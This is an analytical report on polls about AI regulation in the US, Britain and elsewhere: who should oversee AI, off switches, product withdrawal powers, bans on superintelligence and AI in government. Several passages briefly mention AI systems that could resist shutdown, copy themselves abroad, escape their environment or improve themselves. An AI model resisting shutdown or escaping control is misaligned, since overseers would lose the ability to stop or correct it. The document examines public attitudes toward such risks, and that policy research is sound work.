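In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters wanted careful AI development, but they disagreed about who should regulate it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. The poll had 1,001 respondents and a margin of error of ±3 points, so it can't reliably rank the top three.

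The industry came first partly because the question split government into three options: the states, Congress and the president. Together, those options received 61%, very close to the share who preferred government-led safety standards in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. Most voters seem to want a public authority in charge but disagree about which one.

Still, more than a quarter chose the industry, and not all of them wanted AI companies to move faster. Women and voters under 30 were more likely than men and the over-65s to want a slower pace, yet women and younger voters also leaned towards letting the industry monitor itself. They may think that only the companies understand the technology, or that politicians would make things worse. In January 2019, before today's chatbots, GovAI (2019), a research centre on AI governance, reported that Americans trusted tech companies and non-governmental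 organisations more than the government to manage AI.

Other polls have asked the question differently. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked its probability panel whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, and a third were not sure. Fathom asked people how much they trusted several kinds of organisation, so they did not have to pick just one.

| Survey | Question | Answers (%) |
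|---|---|---|
| Balara (Fox News), December 2025 | Who should regulate AI | Tech industry 28, states 26, Congress 24, president 11 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Which government should lead | Federal 52, states 15, not sure 33 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Who should set safety standards | Government 62, companies 24 |
| Fathom, spring 2026 | Whom people trust | Independent experts 71, tech companies 61, federal agencies 51, elected officials 37 |

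Fathom's four figures add up to 220%, so the average respondent trusted about two of the four. The Fox News question allowed only one answer, which makes disagreement look deeper than it is, because a voter whose first choice is her state government may also be content with a federal agency. Fathom is not a neutral source, since it recommends giving outside experts a larger role in AI oversight and they ranked highest in its survey. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no money from AI companies.

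### Doubts about the government and the companies

In its May 2026 survey, CBS News asked whether US government policy would "make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways". Two-thirds of respondents said it probably or certainly would not, and only 6% said it certainly would. Most people in every age group were doubtful, as were 80% of Democrats and 76% of independents, compared with 47% of Republicans.

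This question measured what people expected, and they could have had two different reasons for a pessimistic answer. Some may think the government would regulate AI badly, and others may think it will hardly regulate AI at all. The second group could be large, since 68% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that summer that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much.

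In the March poll, CBS News also found little confidence that AI companies would ensure AI was used appropriately. In May, 78% thought the companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, and 78% thought they were doing so to replace human workers. Most people also thought the companies had better aims, such as scientific and medical advances (71%).

These suspicions seem to contradict Fathom's finding that 61% trust tech companies. If the samples are comparable, at least 39% of Americans both trust the companies and think they are seeking power. People can respect a company's expertise and still suspect its motives, but this overlap suggests that "trust" has a fairly loose meaning in these surveys.

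Choosing a particular body to oversee AI is difficult in practice. People who think AI companies want power won't be satisfied if the companies supervise themselves, and many of these people also doubt that the government will supervise the companies properly. A change of party in Washington wouldn't reassure everyone either, since 39% told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI.

### Whether distrust weakens the demand for oversight

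People who expect a regulator to fail might see no point in creating one. If many people think this way, distrust would reduce support for oversight itself. Alternatively, people who distrust regulators might want oversight as much as anyone else and disagree only about who should provide it.

The most direct test supports the second possibility. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the US, in December 2025. On average, respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation at 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. After allowing for age, education, perceived risk and several other traits, people who trusted their government were no more likely to support regulation than people who did not.

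Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with more confidence in their government had a stronger preference for rules made by governments rather than technology firms. They showed each respondent nine pairs of imaginary proposals, which varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Across the whole sample, aiming at safety instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by about 12 percentage points, roughly four times the effect of having governments rather than firms develop the rules.

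Lundgren and Tallberg call these analyses of trust exploratory because they did not plan them in advance. They also combined data from the seven countries, so opposite patterns in different countries could have cancelled out.

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 1,099 US adults in the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey. People who trusted governments less were more likely to support slowing AI down, with a correlation of −0.28, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. But they usually distrusted AI companies and AI systems too, and people who distrusted those were also more likely to support a slowdown.

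Bullock and colleagues therefore compared people who had similar trust in companies and AI and saw similar risks. Among them, the relationship reversed, and those who trusted governments more were slightly more supportive of both a slowdown and a ban. A typical difference in trust (one standard deviation) went with a difference of an eighth to a quarter of a point in support for a slowdown on a seven-point scale, depending on how the researchers measured trust. Perceived risk had at least three times as much influence.

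So distrust of government may weaken the demand for limits a little, but it usually comes with distrust of companies, which strengthens that demand. Economists have found a similar pattern outside AI. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compared countries and argued that distrust creates public demand for regulation, and that people in low-trust countries want more government intervention even though they know their government is corrupt. A bad regulator can still seem better to them than letting businesses they don't trust do as they like.

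American Democrats in 2026 fit this pattern. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that they had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Yet 80% of Democrats told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 58% of Republicans. And 57% of Democrats wanted the federal government to take the lead, compared with 47% of Republicans, even though a president most Democrats opposed was running it. Democrats often favour regulation in other areas, so distrust of the president may have reduced their demand for AI regulation, but it clearly had not removed it.

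A proposal can lose support once it gives a specific power to a specific body that people distrust, as may have happened among Democrats when the AI Policy Institute asked about national security testing. Giving the job to independent experts would avoid some of this resistance, but experts can't make a company open its systems to inspection unless the law requires it. Elected officials would have to pass that law, and only 37% of Fathom's respondents trusted them.

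## Surveys in Britain and other countries

Most polls on pauses, off switches and bans come from the United States. Pollsters elsewhere have more often asked about regulation in general, and some of the largest majorities come from questions that specify almost no details.

### "Careful management"

In January and February 2023, before the open letter calling for a pause, GovAI had YouGov and Deltapoll survey 13,350 people in the US and ten European countries. In *Preliminary Survey Results*, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues report that 91% agreed that AI "is a technology that requires careful management".

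People with almost any view of AI policy can agree with that statement. A chief executive who opposes all regulation can agree because she thinks her company already manages its systems carefully, and so can someone who wants a ban. The statement doesn't specify who should manage AI or what that might require giving up, and disagreeing more or less means saying that carelessness is fine. In July of the same year, only 49% of US voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute supported a legally enforced pause.

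The answers may not have much to do with AI. In a 2018 survey, GovAI gave Americans versions of the statement about AI, robots or both, and found no significant difference between the responses.

Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the statement "invites consent" and argue that changes over time are more informative, since the wording stayed the same. Agreement in the US rose from 83% in 2018 to 91% in 2023, while the "don't know" share fell by six points, so most of the rise could have come from people who previously had no opinion. But the share who "totally" agreed also rose, from 52% to 71%, which is harder to explain that way. Americans apparently felt more strongly by 2023 that AI needs care, though the question cannot show what they wanted done.

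### A power to stop harmful products

For *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, worked with the Alan Turing Institute to survey 3,513 UK residents between 25 October and 24 November 2024. Of those surveyed, 88% said it was important for the government or regulators, and not just private companies, to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm to the public.

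The sample is better than most. It came from the probability panel of NatCen, a British social research organisation, and 62% of the 5,650 panel members invited took part. (That rate leaves out people who declined to join the panel in the first place, so it isn't comparable with AP-NORC's 7.4%.)

The wording is less clear than the sampling. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes the power in one place as applying when a product "causes harm", and in another as applying when it poses a risk of serious harm. A regulator with only the first power would have to wait until a product had harmed someone. The question also combined the government with independent regulators, although people may trust one and not the other. In Diffusion's *UK Compass*, a YouGov survey of 2,911 UK adults in December 2025, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI.

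Respondents were probably thinking of fairly ordinary products. The Ada Lovelace survey covered eight uses of AI, including driverless cars, mental health chatbots and software that assesses loan applications, and asked people whether they had come across scams and deepfakes. The 88% therefore looks more like support for consumer protection than concern about losing control of a very capable system.

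The institute asked again in a late 2025 poll of 1,928 UK adults. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% supported a power to halt the use and distribution of AI tools found to cause harm, and 85% supported a power to remove harmful tools from public access. Parker works for the institute and uses the results to argue for binding regulation.

The poll also asked about trade-offs, and 89% of respondents agreed that companies should not roll out AI products "until they are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down". Almost three-quarters accepted limits or bans on some uses for ethical or social reasons, even at the expense of the economy. Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries on AI "even if this means lighter rules". This last statement argued for less regulation, so the low figure suggests that people were not simply agreeing with whatever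 they read.

### Withdrawing a product and switching off a system

The British 88% is support for a power to withdraw a product, whereas the American 86% is support for a guaranteed off switch. A power to withdraw a product is a legal power over a company. If a regulator investigates and decides that the product is too harmful, it can order the company to stop supplying it, either by taking it off the market or by blocking customers' access. If the company refuses, the regulator can go to court. Regulators already deal with unsafe medicines in much this way.

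An off switch is a technical mechanism that has to stop a running system, possibly within seconds, even if the system is acting in ways its operators did not intend.

A legal power to order an AI system's withdrawal and a technical means of switching it off can each exist without the other. Without the legal power, nobody outside a company can make it use its switch. If a system has already copied itself to computers abroad, the company may be unable to obey a withdrawal order even if it is willing to.

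A company that withdraws a chatbot from sale may still keep using the model for its own research. That would satisfy someone worried about harm to customers, but not someone worried about what the model might do inside the company.

A legal order is probably enough to withdraw most current products, because the company can cut off access. But according to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, superintelligent AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, replicate itself and resist shutdown. If that is right, a law allowing regulators to withdraw such a system would have little effect without a technical way to enforce it.

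The Ada Lovelace Institute noted in 2025 that British regulators had no statutory power to restrict the sale of AI products, except in narrow areas such as medical devices. Many survey respondents may have assumed that they were approving a power that regulators already had.

### British polls on stopping or banning AI

Britons have been less keen on stopping AI research altogether. In 2024, Public First and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, surveyed more than 2,000 UK adults. A ban on new AI research was the only policy that more people opposed than supported, according to ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024). Americans also rejected such a ban in Public First's polls.

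The Center for Data Innovation (2024) reports that only 21% of respondents in the same survey thought trying to create superintelligence was a good idea, and that 40% had been unaware that leading AI developers had this goal. The 79% who didn't consider it a good idea can't all be counted as supporters of a ban, because some may not want to outlaw it.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on the most capable systems, asked about prohibition directly. It commissioned YouGov to survey 2,344 UK adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports these levels of support:

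| Proposal | Support (%) |
|---|---|
| A safety regime for AI development | 87 |
| Mandatory testing of advanced models by the AI Safety Institute, a government body | 82 |
| Prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment | 75 |
| Halting the quick development of superintelligence | 73 |
| A licensing regime | 71 |
| Prohibiting AI that could repeatedly improve itself | 63 |
| Prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans | 60 |

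Fewer respondents supported prohibiting smarter-than-human AI than prohibiting AI that might escape. That makes sense, since an escape sounds bad in itself, while a system smarter than humans might also find new medicines. At least 13% of respondents wanted to halt the quick development of superintelligence but did not support prohibiting smarter-than-human AI. Some of them may have only wanted companies to slow down, because "halting the quick development" could mean either stopping development or slowing it.

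ControlAI's summary paraphrases the questions, so a reader can't tell whether respondents heard any drawbacks or whether the prohibition was meant to be permanent. It also leaves out the shares who were opposed or unsure. The 60% figure is good evidence that a British majority agreed with some version of a ban in early 2025, but much weaker evidence of how many people would accept a particular law.

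More recent British polls have covered milder measures. The polling company Opinium interviewed the public, students and employers between 16 and 29 April 2026 for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). King's College London reports majority support for close regulation of AI firms even if it slows development. The question included a drawback, as Quinnipiac's question about safety standards did, but many people would welcome slower development.

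Censuswide surveyed 2,000 UK adults about AI agents in their own lives. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported the results in *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* ("84% of Britons are not ready to give AI agents significant control", 2026). The 84% seems to combine three groups: 34% would give agents no control at all, 27% would let an agent prepare actions but wait for a person's approval, and 23% would let it carry out routine tasks but ask permission for important ones. Half of the sample therefore accepted agents under some form of human oversight, a more favourable result than the headline suggests.

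### Whether British demand for regulation is growing

Diffusion found that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, while 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines. It describes this as the latest measure of support that "has been climbing consistently for years", from 62% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2022–23 survey to 72% in 2024 and 89% in the institute's late-2025 poll.

Those figures come from three different questions. The 62% and the 72% are the shares who said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, one of several answers they could choose, though NatCen also describes the 72% as support for laws. People who are already comfortable with AI, or never will be, might want strict laws without choosing that answer. The 89% is the share who wanted proof of safety before products are rolled out, and Diffusion's 85% comes from a question in which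 only the stronger-laws option promised safety. The ten-point rise on the repeated question is probably real, but the apparent jump after 2024 could be entirely due to the change of question.

Age differences are more consistent in Britain than in the American polls. Diffusion found that 63% of people aged 18 to 24 were concerned about the future of AI, compared with 78% of those aged 55 and over, although concern dipped among people in their late thirties and early forties. In June 2026, the Office for National Statistics found that 47% of people aged 16 to 29 expected AI to benefit them, compared with 16% of those aged 70 and over. In the Ada Lovelace survey, adults under 45 were more inclined to make companies responsible for safety, while those over 55 preferred an independent regulator. Online panels may attract young people who like technology, but that can't explain the age difference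 in the Ada Lovelace survey, which used a random sample.

### Other countries

Results from Australia resemble those from Britain and the US. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports that almost two-thirds of Australians thought AI was moving too fast. It also says that "most" thought the risks outweighed the benefits, but the figure it gives is 46%. The sponsor campaigns for regulation, which may explain the wording.

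Much of the international research is also Western. YouGov surveyed almost 25,000 people across 12 Western countries in September and December 2025. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a January 2025 review for GovAI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues described the Global South as "starkly underrepresented" in surveys about AI and warned against applying their mainly American and European findings elsewhere. They noted that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the US and Britain.

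This optimism does not necessarily mean that people in those countries want less regulation. In Britain, Diffusion found that 30% of ethnic minority respondents were excited about AI, compared with 17% of white British respondents. Yet 79% of the ethnic minority respondents wanted strong regulation, only seven points fewer than the white British respondents. A survey of British minorities can't replace one in Delhi or Shanghai, but it shows that excitement about AI and support for strong regulation can go together.

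### Questions without a British counterpart

The published results of these British and Australian surveys do not include several questions that shaped the American debate, such as whether powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch, whether development should pause for six months, and whether people prefer a temporary ban to mandatory safety measures. They also do not include Quinnipiac's choice between slowing down and stopping. Pollsters may have asked some of these questions outside the US in surveys that attracted less attention, but the well-known percentages describe Americans. The table pairs some American results with the nearest British ones.

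| American question | Agree or support (%) | Nearest British question | Agree or support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (Pew, February 2026) | 63 | AI is developing too fast (Diffusion, December 2025) | 65 |
| Guaranteed off switch (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 86 | Power to stop the use of a harmful product (Ada Lovelace Institute, October–November 2024) | 88 |
| Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe (Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025) | 64 | No rollout of AI products until proved safe (Parker, late 2025) | 89 |
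| Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support (Future of Life Institute, February 2026) | 69 | Prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans (ControlAI, January 2025) | 60 |

Only the questions in the top row are nearly the same. In the third row, the British statement would let companies keep developing AI as long as they did not release it, while the American proposal would stop development, so the 25-point gap doesn't show that Britons are more cautious.

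Where the questions do match, British and American answers are very similar. Almost equal shares said AI was moving "too fast", and only 2% in each survey said it was moving too slowly. YouGov also found that 75% of 1,287 UK adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, while Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. A British poll on an off switch would therefore probably find a large majority in favour. How Britons would choose between a ban and safety rules is harder to guess, because the American answers changed so much with the alternative offered.

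## Surveys on replacing politicians with AI

Large majorities in Britain and the United States want someone to be able to stop dangerous AI. Pollsters have less often asked whether AI should replace politicians. The best-known results come from two surveys by IE University's Center for the Governance of Change, conducted in January 2019 and January 2021. Both predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so few respondents had ever talked to a capable AI system, and most had to imagine what one would do in government.

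### The 2019 survey

For *European Tech Insights 2019*, the Center for the Governance of Change asked 2,576 European adults how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". Overall, 25% were somewhat or totally in favour, ranging from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands. The methodology lists seven countries, but the results cover eight.

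The 25% figure is probably a little too low. The national results average 29%, and only Portugal's is below 25%. A likely reason is that the overall figure includes people who skipped the question, while the national figures exclude them. On another question in the survey, 14% gave no response. If the same share skipped this one, 25% of all respondents would be 29% of those who answered.

The center aimed for 300 respondents per country from an opt-in SurveyMonkey panel and reports a margin of error of 3%. The usual formula gives ±5.7 points for a sample of that size, so the differences between most of the countries could be due to chance, though the Dutch result is high enough to stand out.

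IE University announced the finding under the title *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, but the question did not mention politicians or ask respondents to choose between them and AI. Someone could be happy for AI to decide how much electricity the country should store for the winter and still want elected ministers to decide everything else and overrule the AI if necessary.

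### The 2021 survey

In 2021 the center asked 2,769 adults in nine European countries, the United States and China about giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm. IE University reports that 51% of Europeans supported the idea, including 16% who were strongly in favour. In the United States 60% opposed it, while in China 75% supported it.

The table compares the European results with those from 2019. The last two columns come from a different question in the 2021 survey, in which respondents chose whether a human or AI should make certain decisions about them. All figures are percentages.

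| Country | AI makes important decisions (2019) | Algorithm takes some seats (2021) | Prefer AI to decide on my welfare payments (2021) | Prefer AI to decide on my mortgage (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 26 | 66 | 41 | 25 |
| Italy | 28 | 59 | 37 | 22 |
| Estonia | – | 56 | 37 | 35 |
| Poland | – | 55 | 31 | 28 |
| France | 25 | 52 | 24 | 15 |
| Sweden | – | 47 | 32 | 31 |
| Germany | 31 | 46 | 24 | 24 |
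| Netherlands | 43 | 44 | 22 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | 31 | 31 | 22 | 20 |

With about 250 respondents per country, each national result has a margin of error of roughly ±6 points. Only Spain and Italy had a clear majority in favour, and only the UK had a clear majority against (69%). The other six countries were within the margin of error of an even split, including the Netherlands (56% against) and Germany (54% against).

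The 51% for Europe is also a very narrow majority. It is a plain average of the nine countries, so Estonia counts as much as Germany. Weighting the countries by population would make the average almost exactly 50%. The survey is good evidence that Europeans were about evenly divided on this question, but not that most of them supported the idea.

Support was highest among people aged 25 to 34 (60%) and 35 to 44 (56%), and lowest among those aged 55 to 64 (43%). Among adults aged 18 to 24 it was 47%, the same as among people over 64, so the university was only partly right to emphasise that younger people were more open to the proposal. In 2019 the center had found no significant difference by age.

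Respondents were more cautious about decisions that affected them personally. The center told them that AI can make decisions "with accuracy often surpassing humans", a strong hint in AI's favour. Even so, only 33% preferred AI to a human for approving a work visa, 30% for welfare payments and 25% for a mortgage. So at least 18% of Europeans must have favoured an algorithm in parliament while wanting a human to decide on their own visa. A vote in parliament may have seemed more remote to them, or they may have thought the remaining human members could keep the algorithm in check.

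### How a quarter and a half can both be right

The 2019 question was about who takes important decisions. The 2021 proposal would replace only some legislators, and the rest could still outvote the algorithm. In a 300-member parliament where an algorithm held 50 seats, it could pass a law only with the votes of at least 101 of the 250 human members, who could also pass laws without it. A person who would never let AI run the country might accept that arrangement.

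Other research also suggests that people are more willing to give AI a share of power than full control. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* describes a 2024 study in which more than 60% of the sample approved of a system that gave politicians 75% of the weight in decisions and AI 25%. Participants were more willing to give AI some weight in technical matters, though even there they preferred to defer to human experts.

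The 2021 question also proposed having fewer politicians, which many people support for reasons unrelated to AI. In September 2020, four months before the survey, about 70% of Italian voters approved cutting the number of members of parliament from 945 to 600. Some Italians who supported the algorithm may have cared mainly about having fewer politicians. The center did not ask about a smaller parliament without an algorithm, so its results can't show how many did.

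These differences in wording do not fully explain the results. Support in 2021 was 40 points higher in Spain and 31 points higher in Italy, but it was unchanged in the UK and only one point higher in the Netherlands. If people found partial replacement easier to accept, support should have been higher in every country. Sampling error could hide a modest rise in the UK and the Netherlands, but it cannot account for the size of the increases in Spain and Italy.

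The pandemic may have changed opinion more in some countries than in others. The center also switched from SurveyMonkey to panels recruited by Netquest and its affiliates, which may have reached different kinds of people in some countries. Because both the question and the panel changed, the rise from 25% to 51% is not evidence that Europeans became more supportive of AI government in two years.

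### American polls in 2025

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement. Semini (2025), in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, reports that Diella's speech to parliament included the words "not here to replace people". *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, by Kayser-Bril, reports that a decree made Rama responsible for setting up the system and for how it worked, and that it was not really part of the government. A person could therefore approve of an "AI minister" like Diella without wanting AI to have any political authority.

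Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 60% of US adults surveyed in June 2025 thought AI should play no role in making decisions about how to govern the country. Another 23% would give it a small role and 4% a big one, while 13% were not sure. Of the ten possible uses of AI that respondents considered, only two had a higher share saying "no role at all": judging whether two people could fall in love (66%) and advising people about their faith in God (73%).

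This is the strongest single result on the subject, because the 5,023 respondents came from a probability panel and could say they were not sure. Its main weakness is the word "role", which could mean anything from summarising public comments for a senator to writing the law. If some of the 27% were thinking only of tasks like summarising comments, support for giving AI real authority was below 27%.

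A poll of younger voters found much more support for a far more radical proposal. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a survey of 1,496 likely US voters under 40, conducted with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, between 31 October and 2 November. Of these voters, 41% supported taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy decisions, while 49% opposed this and 10% were unsure.

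The pollster also found 36% support for letting AI determine people's rights, including rights to speech, religion and property, and 35% support for putting AI in control of the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war. Opposition to each proposal was 56%.

The wording probably raised support. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) show that respondents first read that "many Americans are unhappy" with the effectiveness of government officials, agencies and politicians. The question also had respondents assume that AI would continue to improve. It did not mention risks or whether voters could take the power back.

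Careless answers may have raised it too. The demographic tables from Rasmussen Reports show high support in some groups that seem to have little in common:

| Group | Support for AI control of most policy (%) |
|---|---|
| Did not finish high school (86 people) | 70 |
| Met someone through a dating app or website in the past year | 59 |
| Currently in higher education | 57 |
| Strongly approve of President Trump | 57 |
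| Say religion is very important in their daily life | 54 |
| All respondents | 41 |

In the published tables, each of these groups chose the answer listed first for its question, and "strongly support" was also listed first for the question about lawmakers. If respondents saw the answers in that order, people who always clicked the top option would produce this pattern. Age could explain some of the pattern, since students and dating app users tend to be younger, but not the result for religion. If one respondent in ten always chose the first answer, support among the others would be about 34%.

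Support was also high among Hispanic and younger voters, groups that bogus respondents often claim to belong to. It was 59% among Hispanic voters, compared with 33% among white voters. By age, it was 48% among those 18 to 24 and 53% among those 25 to 29, but only 27% among those 35 to 39. Some of these differences may be real, but a drop of 26 points within about ten years of age is very steep, and confirming it would require a probability sample.

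Adults under 40 are a little over a third of US adults, so the Pew and Rasmussen results could both be correct if fewer than one in five older adults accepted any role for AI in governing. That would be a large gap between generations. A simpler explanation for the difference between the polls is that Rasmussen's overstates support among young people.

### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public views on AI, has asked people around the world a milder version of the question. In each round of its Global Dialogues, about 1,000 people answer questions online and respond to each other's ideas. In the fourth round, in 2025, 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*.

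The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that slightly more people agreed in each of three rounds between March and August 2025. The increase does not seem to have lasted. The share in the later ninth round was 36.6%, and its difference from the fourth round could easily be due to chance.

*Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025, says that 58% of respondents thought AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. That figure is probably a mistake, because 58% is also the share who trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, puts the share who thought AI could decide better at 37%.

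Far fewer people want AI to make decisions for them than think it could make better decisions than elected representatives. In the ninth round, the Collective Intelligence Project asked how people would most like their community to make decisions. Only 3.7% chose an AI that would decide on their behalf, while 49.7% chose one that would help them understand the issues and leave the decision to them. About one participant in three must have thought AI could do better than elected representatives but preferred some other way of deciding.

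The project also asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. At least 45% of every demographic group endorsed one explanation, that humans should decide because they are the ones who live with the results.

The 1,103 participants in the ninth round came from 69 countries through the online platform Prolific. They were mostly urban, used digital technology a lot, and 67% were under 35. The results are therefore not estimates for the world's population, and the project does not present them that way. Such participants are probably more open to AI than the general public, so the very low support for letting it decide is unlikely to be due to a sample hostile to the technology.

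The surveys describe the transfer of power in very different ways, and support varies accordingly.

| Survey | Respondents | What AI would do | Support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for the Governance of Change, January 2019 | Adults in eight European countries | Make important decisions about running the country | 25 |
| IE University, January 2021 | Adults in nine European countries | Take some seats in parliament | 51 |
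| IE University, January 2021 | US adults | Take some seats in the legislature | 40 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | US adults | Play a big or small role in governing | 27 |
| Rasmussen Reports, October–November 2025 | Likely US voters under 40 | Control most public policy decisions | 41 |
| Collective Intelligence Project, ninth round | Online participants in 69 countries | Make community decisions on people's behalf | 3.7 |

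In the table, majorities favoured only proposals in which AI would share power with human politicians. They did so in the 2021 survey, in both Europe (51%) and China (75%), and in the 2024 study that gave AI a quarter of the weight. Some of the other results showed large minorities in favour.

### Whether distrust of politicians explains the answers

IE University's researchers thought that people were turning to AI because they had lost faith in politicians. In 2019 the center's executive director, Diego Rubio, said the result "probably relates" to growing mistrust of governments and politicians. In 2021 Oscar Jonsson, one of the main researchers on that year's survey, told CNBC that belief in democracy had been declining for decades. This explanation is plausible, but neither published report includes a question about trust in politicians, so the surveys can't show whether people who distrusted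 politicians were more likely to favour AI.

Distrust alone does not make people want AI in power, since distrust is much more common than support for the idea. Pulse-Z cites a Pew study from June 2025 in which a median of 64% of people across 12 high-income democracies were dissatisfied with how democracy was working. That same month, 27% of Americans accepted at least some role for AI in governing.

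The Global Dialogues had similar results. In the fourth round, 28% of participants trusted elected officials to act in their best interests, and 38% thought AI could make better decisions than government representatives. At least 34% therefore neither trusted elected officials nor thought AI could make better decisions. At least 20% trusted their chatbot but did not agree that AI could make better decisions than representatives.

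People who feel powerless may see AI as a further loss of control. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants rated their trust in government at 3.0 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also tended to agree that their country was losing control over important government decisions. Yet 49% wanted the government to use less AI, and 19% wanted more. That question covered AI in public administration as well as politics, so it is an indirect test.

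In the Rasmussen poll, support for AI rule was lowest among Trump's strongest critics. Only 24% of them were in favour, compared with 51% of those who somewhat disapproved of him, 48% of those who somewhat approved and 57% of those who strongly approved. This is evidence against the idea that anger at those in power makes people want AI rule, although approval of a president is not the same as trust in politicians. Careless answers may have inflated the 57%, but they can't easily explain why support among the strongest critics was only about half as high as in the two middle groups.

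Ideology may matter more than approval of the government. In the same poll, 55% of conservatives and 28% of liberals supported the proposal, though support was similar among Republicans (46%) and Democrats (42%). *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, based on an April 2023 survey in Israel, also found that political views affected attitudes. Strong critics of Trump are mostly liberal, so their low support may reflect liberals' dislike of AI rule rather than trust in Congress.

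The best evidence for the distrust explanation comes from comparing countries in IE University's 2021 survey. In countries where more people preferred AI to a human official for decisions on welfare payments, more people also wanted to give parliamentary seats to an algorithm. The correlation across the nine European countries is about 0.83. For decisions on mortgages, where the human would usually be a bank employee, the correlation is only about 0.25.

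Spain and Italy were among the countries that most supported the algorithm. They were also well above the European average in support for AI in decisions about welfare payments, but around the average for mortgage decisions, at 25% and 22%. If general trust in AI explained their support for the algorithm, they should have been keener on AI for mortgages too. This suggests a specific dissatisfaction with public officials, although nine countries with about 250 respondents each are too few to be confident in the comparison.

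The 2019 results fit this explanation less well. The Netherlands had the highest support that year, although the Dutch usually report more trust in their government than Spaniards or Italians do. China's 75% in 2021 is also hard to attribute to distrust, because Chinese respondents usually report high trust in their government. They were much more willing than Europeans to let AI decide on a mortgage (49%), so a favourable view of the technology seems a better explanation there.

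A more direct test would measure support for AI rule and the possible reasons for it in the same people. *Supporting the technocracy of artificial intelligence* provides such data from a representative sample in Spain, the European country most in favour of replacing politicians with an algorithm in 2021. The data cover support for a government led by AI, political ideology, socioeconomic status and fear of financial or social decline, so researchers can check whether Spaniards who fear decline are more likely to support such a government.

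## Whether the same people want human control and AI in politics

Among likely US voters, 86% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, while 25% or 51% of Europeans, depending on the question, have favoured giving AI some political power. These may be different people, some wary of AI and others keen on it. The same people may also want both and see no conflict, because an AI legislator could still have an off switch and voters could still remove it. Or people may answer inconsistently, because they think of machines out of control when asked about powerful AI and of politicians they dislike when asked about parliament.

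### The smallest possible overlap

If a% of a population hold one view and b% hold another, the smallest share that can hold both is:

minimum overlap = a + b − 100

The smallest possible overlap between two views is the sum of their percentages minus 100, or zero if the result is negative. If 86% of a population want an off switch and 25% want AI to make important decisions, at least 11% must want both, because only 14% don't want the switch. That 11% is 44% of those who favour AI decisions. If 51% would give an algorithm seats, the minimum overlap with those who want an off switch is 37% of the population, or about 73% of those who would give an algorithm seats.

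These numbers only illustrate the method, because they combine American voters in 2026 with European adults in 2019 and 2021. Two polls of young American voters match each other more closely. Rasmussen Reports found that 41% of likely voters under 40 would let AI control most public policy, and the AI Policy Institute found that 74% of likely voters aged 18 to 34 wanted an off switch. If the two samples are comparable, at least 15% of young likely voters hold both views, which is at least 37% of those who would give AI control.

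The overlap also can't be larger than the smaller group. With 86% and 25%, at least 61% of the population would want an off switch without wanting AI to make important decisions. Most supporters of an off switch would therefore not favour AI in government.

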